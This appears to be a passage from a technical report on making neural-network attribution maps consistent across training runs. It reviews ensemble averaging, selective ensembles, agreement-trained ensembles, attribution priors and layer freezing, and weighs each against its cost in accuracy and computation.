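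Measuring how $W$ changes as more layers are frozen would test the two accounts of where instability comes from. $W$ should drop sharply once the first layer or two are frozen if the filter account is right, but stay high until few nonlinear layers remain unfrozen if the whole-function account is right. Measuring $B$ with the entire backbone frozen would test Bogaert and Standaert's objection. If $B$ were close to zero, all ten backbones would give nearly the same average map, and freezing any one of them would remove noise without hiding much.

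A useful control would freeze first-layer filters at their random starting values. Chowers and Weiss found that networks perform about as well with such filters as with trained ones. If the maps also became just as stable, the benefit would come from sharing the filters rather than from what the trained filters had learned.

For a network with five convolutional layers, the main experiment would take ten full training runs and 500 partial ones, which is practical for a network as small as the cat-and-dog classifier. For a single pixel with roughly normal scores, ten backbones would leave an uncertainty of about 47% in $V$, and 30 would reduce it to about 26%. Training more heads on the same ten backbones would hardly reduce this uncertainty.

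## Leaving layers free and averaging, or training for agreement

Researchers can leave every layer free, then measure the variation between runs and average it out instead of preventing it. This approach treats a trained network as one sample from all the networks that the same design and data could have produced, and its attribution map as one noisy measurement. Because each sample is a complete retraining, the average also covers the variation between backbones, which freezing would hide.

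### Averaging independent networks

In 2023 Woerl and colleagues proposed averaging as the remedy for the noise they had measured. They train $n$ networks from different seeds, compute each network's map $S_j(x)$ of the same image, and average the maps:

$$\bar S(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}S_j(x).$$

As before, each map is the sum of the mean map $\mu$ and a departure $\varepsilon_j$. Averaging the maps of $n$ networks leaves $\mu$ unchanged. Because the departures are independent, their sum has variance $n\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ reduces its variance to $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2/n$. The noise therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises from $r$ to $\sqrt n\,r$. The gain is about 5.5-fold with 30 networks and about 7-fold with 50.

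A second team that trains its own $n$ networks will get a slightly different average. The earlier formula for the cosine similarity of two maps also applies to two averages, with $\sqrt n\,r$ in place of $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\bar A,\bar B)]\approx\frac{n r^2}{1+n r^2}.$$

For input gradients with $r=0.59$ and $n=30$, $nr^2$ is 10.4, and the expected similarity is 10.4/11.4, or about 0.91. The table shows the formula's results for the ResNet18s trained on Imagenette.

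| Method | SNR of one network | Similarity, single networks | Similarity, averages of 10 | Similarity, averages of 30 | Networks needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 125 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 55 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 19 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4 |

These predictions are too optimistic for the noisiest methods. A mean map computed from 30 networks still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance, which is counted as signal in the SNR, so even maps of pure noise would have an SNR of about 0.18. Subtracting 1/30 from $r^2$ corrects for this. The correction lowers the predicted similarity of two 30-network averages only from 0.91 to 0.90 for input gradients, but from 0.65 to 0.47 for SHAP on the CIFAR-10 VGG19s, where the measured SNR was 0.25. Woerl and colleagues state that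 averaging 30 networks raises every SNR well above 1, but their formula doesn't include this correction. With it, SHAP's SNR after averaging would be about 0.94.

### Ensembles that can abstain

Two groups of networks may also disagree about the class, and then their maps explain different predictions. The selective ensembles that Black and colleagues introduced in 2021 address this by sometimes refusing to predict. The procedure for one image is:

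1. Train $n$ networks from different seeds and let each one vote for a class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of those votes were a coin toss.
3. If that probability is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.05, return the winning class. Otherwise abstain.
4. To explain a prediction, average the networks' gradient maps for the winning class.

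Suppose ten networks split 9 to 1. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, with probability 2 × (10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.021, so the ensemble returns the majority prediction. For an 8 to 2 split the probability is 0.109, so the ensemble abstains. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance with probability 2/32 = 0.0625.

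| Networks | Votes needed if only two classes get votes | Abstentions, Fashion-MNIST | Abstentions, bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 12 | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 15 | 3.6% | 1.9% |

Black and colleagues proved that, on any image, the chance that a selective ensemble returns a class other than the one most retrained networks would choose is at most $\alpha$. In their experiments, no two selective ensembles returned different classes for the same test case. For 2.6% of Fashion-MNIST images, at least two ordinary ensembles of 20 networks, which never abstain, returned different classes.

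This guarantee covers the predicted class but not the attributions, since twenty networks can all predict the same class while relying on different features. Most of the improvement in the maps comes from plain averaging, which roughly doubled the agreement on key measures. Abstaining helped further mainly on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants on which single networks often disagreed about the class. The tissue networks' maps could improve less because they already agreed closely, perhaps in part because every run started from the same pretrained ResNet50.

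Black and colleagues describe the agreement as rising linearly with the number of networks. That can hold only over a limited range, because a correlation cannot exceed 1 and the formula above predicts that the curve flattens.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) stresses that an ensemble is itself a random draw, so a second ensemble of equally good models may give a different prediction for the same case. The paper proposes a score that flags such cases in advance using only one ensemble.

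### More agreement from fewer trained networks

Ley and colleagues looked for ways to get the benefit of a large ensemble from a few trained networks. One was to add noise to copies of each network, as described earlier, and another was to take more networks from a path between two trained ones.

Networks on the straight path between two sets of weights often work poorly. Swapping the two filters in run A from the earlier two-filter example, along with their head weights, gives a network that computes the same function. Both networks give the image (5, 2, 1) a score of 21. Halfway between them, both filters are (0, 0.5, 0.5) and both head weights are 2.5, so the score drops to 7.5.

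A curved path can avoid such bad regions. If $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the weights of the two networks, the path is

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\omega_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2\,\omega_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where $\theta$ determines how the path bends. For each batch, training picks a random point on the path and adjusts the weights to reduce the error there. Every point then gives a usable network, and the ensemble averages the outputs of many of them. The combined method also adds noise to each of these networks.

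Ley and colleagues tested this on tabular financial data. They used a strict measure of how often two ensembles had the same five strongest features, with the same signs. On the home-equity loans, single networks almost never matched. Ordinary averaging took 12 trained networks to reach about 40%, while the combined method took two. On Adult Income, a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the combined method passed 60% with four networks, while ordinary averaging took 20. The next table gives the results for SmoothGrad with four trained networks per ensemble.

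| Dataset | Single network | Ordinary average of 4 | Combined method from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Adult Income | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Default Credit | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

With a version of SHAP, the combined method's advantage over ordinary averaging was smaller on every dataset, and it disappeared on German Credit. The method reduces computation only during training, because every network in the ensemble still has to run each time someone uses the ensemble.

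It is unclear how well these savings would carry over to convolutional networks and images. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout so that explanations would vary more. Agreement could also keep rising after the added noise had started to make the predictions worse.

### Training the networks to agree

Averaging starts only once training is over. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, instead made agreement part of the training objective. They train ten sub-models side by side, each with a different seed or data order. A small extra network, the discriminator, receives a SHAP explanation and guesses which sub-model it came from. The sub-models minimise

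$$\sum_i\Big[\text{CE}\big(m_i(x),y\big)-\beta\,\text{CE}\big(D(E_i(x)),i\big)\Big],$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The first term is sub-model $m_i$'s error on the correct answer $y$. The second is the discriminator's error when it tries to identify sub-model $i$ from the explanation $E_i(x)$. It has a minus sign, so the sub-models benefit from confusing the discriminator. The weight $\beta$ was 0.1 in the experiments. The sub-models and the discriminator take turns at training, and the finished ensemble averages the sub-models' outputs.

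Watson and colleagues then retrained whole ensembles and measured how well their explanations agreed, using separability-based consistency.

| Task | Ordinary network | Ensemble trained to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital (MIMIC-IV) | 0.024 | 0.101 |
| Malignant breast tumours | 0.123 | 0.445 |
| Raised blood sugar | 0.586 | 0.937 |
| Level of blood sugar | 0.527 | 0.600 |
| Type of DNA | 0.343 | 0.556 |
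| Kingdom of an organism | 0.222 | 0.294 |

The hospital records showed the largest relative gain, with the score rising about fourfold to 0.101. At that score, a simple classifier could still identify the run about 95% of the time, compared with 99% before.

The discriminator performs nearly the same task as the classifier behind the consistency score, so the method optimises something close to the measure used to judge it. But a second measure, which compares the overall distributions of the explanations, also improved on all six tasks, by 5% to 85%, so the gain is not just an artefact of the score. Explanations can also agree by becoming uninformative. If every feature always had the same importance, the discriminator could only guess, but the sub-models would then have to predict the same class for every patient, which the first term of the objective discourages.

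Training for agreement did not remove the need for averaging. On the raised blood-sugar task, a randomly chosen sub-model scored only 0.264, compared with 0.586 for the ordinary network. Averaging the weights of each sub-model's last ten saved versions, and then averaging the results across sub-models, worked better. This produced a single network whose consistency exceeded the full ensemble's on four of the six tasks. These scores measure only how consistent the explanations are, and averaging weights can ruin a network's predictions, so anyone using this method should also check the network's accuracy. Watson and colleagues tested only tabular data and left images for later work.

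### Attribution priors

An attribution prior adds a penalty to the training error for attributions that lack some desired property. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) developed several. Such a penalty pushes all runs towards the same kind of map without comparing them with one another.

In 2020 Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, applied the idea to convolutional networks that read DNA. They assumed that no meaningful motif is shorter than six or seven letters, so a good map should consist of bumps at least that wide. A Fourier transform rewrites a map as a sum of waves. Wide bumps need mostly slow waves, while isolated spikes need fast ones. If $\hat m_i$ is the share of the map's total wave strength at frequency $i$, the penalty is

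$$L_p=1-\sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i,\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}1 & i\le T\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+(i-T)^{s}} & i>T.\end{cases}$$

Waves up to the limit $T$ add nothing to the penalty. With $s=0.2$, the value used for every network, the weight falls to ½ just above the limit and to ⅓ at 32 steps above it. A map with 80% of its strength below the limit and 20% at a weight of ⅓ has a penalty of 1 − 0.8 − 0.07 = 0.13. Reversing the shares raises the penalty to 0.53.

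The attributions became more similar across random initialisations on all four datasets and for both kinds of network. The similarity score rose by 21–63% for networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA or whether the stretch is accessible, and by 6–22% for networks that predict a detailed profile along it. The score can far exceed 1, so these percentages can't be converted into correlations. The training penalty applied to gradients, but Tseng and colleagues measured similarity with a version of SHAP, so the benefit extended beyond the method used in training.

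Forcing maps into the same shape could make them agree without making them better. Tseng and colleagues tested this on artificial DNA sequences with motifs at known positions. With the prior, the share of importance that fell on motifs rose from 0.22 to 0.66, so the prior improved the maps' content as well as their smoothness.

This is the best evidence that a single convolutional network can give steadier attributions with all its layers free. However, the method depends on knowing roughly what a good attribution map looks like. On mammograms, for example, the same penalty could suppress attributions to tiny specks of calcium, which are a warning sign.

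### Publishing a distribution of scores

Researchers can also report the variation without trying to reduce it. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) did this for P-NET, a network whose hidden units represent genes and biological pathways. P-NET uses genetic data from 1,013 patients to predict whether prostate cancer has spread. Its developers had published the units' importance scores from a single seed.

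Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times with different starting weights, which gave a distribution of scores for every unit. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the published one, and many units kept similar scores. But in each of the last two layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked only second across the retrained ones. A second network, DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was far less stable. The correlations between its runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some runs almost exactly reversed the ranking of others. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also reviewed 25 models of this kind and found that only one had been trained more than once.

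P-NET's scores are for hidden units, but the same approach works for input features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) retrains models on a fixed data split and treats each run's attributions as a sample from a population of explanations. For an image network, the equivalent would be to publish the mean attribution map across runs with the map of standard deviations.

### An average of networks nobody uses

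If a hospital runs one network, the average map of 30 others may mislead an auditor. The hospital's network might rely on the metal token in the X-rays while most of the others rely on the lungs, and the average would then make the hospital's network look safer than it is.

The hospital can avoid this by using the ensemble itself. Differentiation is linear, so

$$\nabla\Big(\frac1n\sum_j f_j(x)\Big)=\frac1n\sum_j\nabla f_j(x).$$

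The average gradient map is therefore the gradient map of a classifier that averages the networks' raw scores. The same holds for Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP with a shared baseline. It doesn't hold for Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero.

Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 of their networks, and the average matched people's ratings of authenticity better than any single network did. They then made attribution maps for the ensemble by masking parts of the picture. LIME's maps were a poor substitute, since they correlated with the ensemble's maps at only about 0.5–0.6.

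### Averages that blur real differences

Suppose half the runs recognise a 7 by its top bar and half by its slanted stem, and each run's map scores 1 for the stroke it uses and 0 for the other. The average map gives both strokes ½, although no network uses both. The standard deviation for each stroke is also ½, the same as if each run used or ignored each stroke independently. The two cases can be told apart by comparing the individual maps, because the correlation between the two scores across runs is −1 when each run uses only one stroke and 0 when the strokes are used independently.

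*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) traces this concern to the statistician Leo Breiman, who described how equally good models can offer several valid interpretations of the same data. But Apicella and colleagues caution that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two networks work differently.

For someone studying handwriting, the blurred map is arguably the better answer, because both strokes do distinguish a 7 from a 1. Similarly, Woerl and colleagues found that pictures generated to maximise a class score often showed more complete features of the class when made with the averaged gradients of 20 networks than with those of one network. But if the goal is to explain a particular classifier, the blur is an error, which keeping the individual maps avoids. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) keeps them for ensembles of equally good models and found, for example, two models whose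 attributions mostly opposed each other.

### The cost of many trainings

Training thirty networks takes thirty times as much computation as training one, and halving the remaining noise takes another 90 networks. This is practical for small networks. Woerl and colleagues ran all their experiments on one PC with a single graphics card. They acknowledge that simple averaging is inefficient and suggest last-layer Grad-CAM where averaging takes too much computation. By the formula above, four networks with Grad-CAM would give about the same agreement as 55 with input gradients, but the map would be much coarser.

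Before retraining a network, it also helps to check that the variation comes from the network and not the explainer, which is why Hwang and colleagues recommend comparing the two. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), networks trained on data from online courses gave very different feature scores when their seed changed, while changing only the explainer's seed had a much smaller effect, so averaging over networks makes sense there. If the explainer caused most of the variation, drawing more samples from one network would take far less computation than retraining.

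### Errors that every run shares

Averaging removes only the differences between runs, so if all 30 networks share a pretrained backbone, the backbone's contribution remains. In the earlier example, the variance was 1 within a backbone and 3 between backbones. An average over 30 heads on one backbone would still have a variance of 3 + 1/30 = 3.03, while an average over 30 networks with separately trained backbones would have a variance of 4/30 = 0.13.

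The attribution method can also add its own bias. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) combined the explanations of ten text classifiers fine-tuned from different seeds and measured which words and positions each method favoured. These preferences differed between methods, so at least some came from the methods rather than the classifiers.

Control experiments can expose part of this bias. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET on randomly shuffled labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The importance scores still agreed across runs, because the network's wiring gave certain units high scores whatever the data. They then subtracted these scores from those obtained with the real labels. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-known role in prostate cancer, kept a high score, while the score of TP53, a gene involved in many processes, became negative.

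Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer. Importance scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and at −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They take this as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, although the subtraction may also have removed some biology that the cancers share.

Shuffling the labels would not expose the metal token in the X-rays. The token predicts the true labels, so networks trained on those labels would still learn to use it, and subtracting the scores from networks trained on shuffled labels would not remove its score. To find it, researchers would have to test the networks on X-rays in which the token no longer indicates the disease, for example by covering it up.

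## What stable attributions cost in accuracy

Making attributions more stable can be expected to lower accuracy, because anything that makes training runs more alike also limits what each run can learn. A network that can't adjust its filters should fit the data less well, and GaborNet's lower accuracy is one example. But the size of the drop in accuracy depends on how much a network needs the frozen layers, and several experiments suggest that it often needs them surprisingly little.

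### Random filters in the first layer

Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting values and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, freezing barely changed accuracy. The difference was also tiny on the training images, so the frozen layer did not noticeably limit how well the networks could fit the data.

Part of the reason is that VGG's first layer computes more numbers from each patch than the patch contains. Each filter covers a 3×3 patch in three colours, which is 27 numbers. The 64 filters compute 64 different weighted sums of these, and 27 random sums are almost always enough to recover the patch exactly. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, but about half of the 64 remain, which is still more than 27. The later layers therefore receive nearly all the information in the image in scrambled form. They can learn to unscramble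 it, and a deeper network has more layers to do this with.

Later layers can't recover information that the first layer discards. The edge detector from the start of this report outputs zero on every flat area. If it were a network's only first-layer filter, the network couldn't distinguish a white wall from a black one, whatever its later layers learned.

Chowers and Weiss measured loss and accuracy, not attributions. Giving every run the same random first layer would remove one source of variation, but each run might learn to decode that layer's output in its own way, so the attribution maps could still differ.

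### Random filters throughout the network

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) went much further and froze every spatial filter in the network at random values. They still trained the 1×1 filters, which cover a single position and so can only mix feature maps. The loss of accuracy depended on whether the network has 1×1 filters after the spatial ones, as ResNet-50 and MobileNet do.

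| Dataset | Loss with 1×1 filters after the spatial ones | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6–1.9 points | at least 16 points |
| ImageNet | 3.2–8.2 points | 35.3 points |

Mixing the outputs of several filters is equivalent to applying one new filter, which is the same mixture of the originals. Take two arbitrary filters with three weights each:

$$0.5\,(1,2,1)-0.5\,(3,2,-1)=(-1,0,1).$$

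The result is an edge detector, although neither original filter is one. Training only has to learn the mixing weights 0.5 and −0.5. In standard designs the match is not exact, because normalisation and a ReLU come between the spatial filters and the 1×1 filters.

Gavrikov and Keuper studied mixing without that interference by replacing each spatial layer with a larger set of spatial filters followed directly by 1×1 filters. The table shows single runs of a ResNet-18 variant on ImageNet.

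| Spatial filters per output map | Accuracy, random and frozen | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no added mixing | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

The steep rise follows from the number of weights in each filter. In a layer with $c$ input maps and $c$ output maps, each 3×3 filter has $9c$ weights, so mixing $9c$ independent random filters, or nine per output map, can produce any filter. With eight per output map, the network can build almost any filter, and the accuracy gap has nearly closed.

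Gavrikov and Keuper used 128 random filters per output map on four smaller datasets, and the frozen networks matched the accuracy of the original ones. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the frozen network reached 61.3% and the original 60.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that random filters reduce overfitting.

Larger filters are harder to replace with mixtures of random filters. A 9×9 filter has nine times as many weights as a 3×3 filter, so building it takes nine times as many random filters. Trained 9×9 filters also vary mainly near the centre, while the mixtures vary equally everywhere and do not easily produce sharp patterns. The accuracy gap therefore grew with filter size, although adding more random filters narrowed it.

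These experiments also did not measure attributions, and there is reason to doubt that random filters would stabilise attribution maps. If the networks stay accurate because their mixing weights can build any filter from the random ones, then two runs with the same random filters can still build different filters.

### Freezing layers during training

Raghu and colleagues found in 2017 that layers near the input usually settle first, and used this finding to design a method called Freeze Training. In an eight-layer network, the first layer stops updating after an eighth of the training, the second after two eighths, and so on. Averaged over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the method slightly improved accuracy on new images for both an ordinary convolutional network and a residual one. It also saved computation, because frozen layers need no updates. Raghu and colleagues compare the method to early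 stopping, a standard way to limit overfitting, with a separate stopping point for each layer.

*Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos* (2025) applies gradual freezing to pretrained networks. The best schedule trained every layer for three passes through the data, then froze 40% of the still-trainable layers at each step. Other schedules did nearly as well. On videos of cataract surgery, a gradually frozen ResNet-50 detected instruments with an average AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 94.4% when all layers stayed trainable.

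Freezing can therefore improve accuracy, but this kind of freezing is unlikely to make attributions agree between runs. Each run freezes its layers at values that depend on its own seed, so two runs can end with different frozen layers. Neither result includes attribution measurements.

### When the new data differ from the old

The images used to pretrain a frozen backbone may look nothing like the new ones. *MMDG-Bench*, a benchmark from June 2026, covers one such situation by testing models on kinds of data absent from their training. Its tests include videos of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Training only the last stage of the convolutional backbone and the classifier gave 66.3% accuracy, while training four stages gave 66.9%. Under a second training framework, accuracy peaked at 67.9% with two trainable stages and fell to 66.8% with three or four. Training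 four stages also took over 50% longer than training one. Freezing the early stages therefore reduced accuracy very little, but every network had at least one trainable stage, so freezing the whole backbone could reduce it more.

*Beyond Backbone Backpropagation* (2026) freezes all the backbone's weights and adapts only its batch normalisation. The usual head, a single linear layer, then generalises poorly, so the paper uses a slightly larger head with batch normalisation and a ReLU, which adds 0.025% to the computation of a ResNet50.

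A nonlinear head and changes to batch normalisation each remove the guarantee that every run gives the same map, although the maps might still agree closely in practice.

*Exploring Layer Freezing in Transfer Learning* (Fazla, Guzman Piedrahita and Manekar, 2024) found that the best number of pretrained layers to keep fell as the new dataset grew, in small networks moved between tasks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pretrained layers supply features that a network could not learn reliably from a few images, but freezing them prevents it from learning better ones when it has many.

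A backbone's accuracy on its original data may be a poor guide to which backbone to freeze. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) took networks trained on public photographs of leaves and tested them on photographs from a local orchard region. The best network on the public photographs, an EfficientNetB5 with an added attention module, had an F1 score of 0.55 on the local ones. A plain EfficientNetB3 reached 0.81 without any local training.

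These figures show that partly frozen networks can still predict accurately on unfamiliar data, but they don't show whether the networks' attributions agree between runs or highlight the right features.

### Reproducible maps can be wrong

For most photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a correct attribution map should highlight. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans. Each image had three to five lesions, either all round or all irregular, and a VGG-16 classified the images by lesion shape. Since only the lesions distinguish the two classes, a correct map should highlight them.

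Their score is a form of precision. If the lesions cover 400 pixels, the score is the share of the map's 400 strongest pixels that lie inside a lesion. If 240 of them do, the score is 0.6.

Oliveira and colleagues compared two pretrained versions of the network, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other trained to tell women's brain scans from men's. They fine-tuned between one and all five blocks of convolutional layers, froze the rest, and trained 15 networks with different seeds for each setting. They kept the most accurate networks and scored their attribution maps only on images that all of these networks classified correctly.

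The networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than those pretrained on brain scans in every setting. But when only one or two blocks were trainable, the ImageNet networks' maps were less precise with every attribution method. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans always had more precise maps.

Precision generally rose as more blocks became trainable, though with some methods it levelled off or dipped slightly at four blocks. All the networks with at least two trainable blocks exceeded 90% accuracy, so freezing can make explanations worse even when a network still performs well. Precision also varied widely between images, including among those classified correctly.

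It is less clear which frozen layers lowered accuracy. Oliveira and colleagues describe fine-tuning the block nearest the input first, which would leave the deeper blocks frozen. Usual practice is the reverse. They conclude that early layers may not transfer well between kinds of images, but if they retrained the early layers first, their results are better evidence about the deeper ones.

The benchmark measures whether maps are correct, not whether they agree between seeds. As one baseline, Oliveira and colleagues applied a Sobel filter, an edge detector much like the one at the start of this report, directly to the scans. Its maps don't depend on the network, so they agree perfectly however often the network is retrained. They can even have some precision, because lesions have edges, but they can't explain the network's decisions.

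For someone studying the brain rather than the classifier, a short formula separates the two properties. Let $t$ be the correct map of an image, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the maps $S$ over many runs, as before. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S-t\rVert^2=\lVert\mu-t\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the variation between runs, which freezing or averaging can reduce. The term before it is the error that all the runs share. Suppose a network with a frozen backbone has a shared error of 9 and no variation, while a fully trainable network has a shared error of 1 and a variation of 4. The trainable network's maps are less reproducible but closer to the truth on average, with a total error of 5 instead of 9. Retraining can measure the variation, but measuring the shared error requires a known correct answer, such as the position of the lesions.

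Text classifiers show a similar tension. Bogaert, Jean and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning is not (always) overfitting artifacts* that fine-tuning all of CamemBERT hardly changed its performance compared with freezing it, but its explanations better isolated words with an intuitive connection to the task. Freezing CamemBERT may therefore make explanations steadier but less plausible, with little change in accuracy. Plausibility is weaker evidence than a known lesion, because a classifier may rely on words that no reader would choose.

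### Accuracy and agreement side by side

The next table shows accuracy alongside agreement across runs. The digit results come from Watson and colleagues, the transformers' accuracies from Bogaert and Standaert, and the transformers' correlations from Bogaert's thesis.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Agreement | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.944 | Separability-based consistency |
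| GaborNet | Digits | 95.0% | 0 | Separability-based consistency |
| Multilayer perceptron | Digits | 98.1% | 0.067 | Separability-based consistency |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | 98.3% | 0.025 | Separability-based consistency |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.065 | Separability-based consistency |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.219 | Separability-based consistency |
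| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 | Separability-based consistency |
| Fine-tuned transformer | News or opinion | 96.0% | About 0.5 (long texts), 0.7 (short texts) | Correlation with the average explanation |
| Frozen transformer | News or opinion | 96.0% | Higher on all eight texts shown | Correlation with the average explanation |

The seven digit models can be compared with one another, and so can the two transformers. But the transformers' scores can't be ranked against the others, because a consistency of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing as a correlation of 0.5.

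No general trade-off between accuracy and consistency appears. Across the seven digit models, the two have a correlation of −0.65, but without the support vector machine it is +0.39. Seven models are too few for either figure to mean much, but the apparent trade-off clearly depends on that one model. Its accuracy was also unusually low, since well-tuned support vector machines exceed 98% on MNIST. A better one might have been nearly as accurate as the small convolutional network without losing consistency.

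GaborNet lost accuracy with no measurable gain in consistency. The main drawback of ensembles is the extra computation they need. The ensemble of ResNets, trained with a method that encourages its members to differ, had the second-highest accuracy and the second-highest consistency. On chest X-rays, an ensemble of three DenseNets raised accuracy from 75.7% to 80.8%, but consistency only from 0.333 to 0.337.

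The transformers are the best evidence that stability can come without a loss of accuracy, because they differ only in how much of the model could change during training. But Bogaert and Standaert compared only the most accurate half of each kind. If one kind had produced more poor models, this selection would have hidden it, so the equal average accuracies describe good runs rather than typical ones.

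Comparisons between tasks are risky even with a single measure. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) found that stability depends on the task, the class and the context of the words. In Bogaert's thesis, models that sorted astrophysics and mathematics abstracts reached 99.8% accuracy, and their explanations differed significantly in stability from those of the news models. Bogaert suspects that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary makes the task easier and the explanations more stable. If so, accuracy and stability would rise together as tasks get easier, rather than trade off.

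*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) did find a trade-off between stability and accuracy when comparing fine-tuned CamemBERT, a transformer, with a simpler classifier built on linguistic features of the articles. The simpler classifier gave more stable explanations but remained less accurate, even after the researchers added more features. They conclude that the transformer uses properties of the text that such a classifier probably can't include. Freezing CamemBERT avoids this loss of accuracy because the frozen layers still compute those properties.
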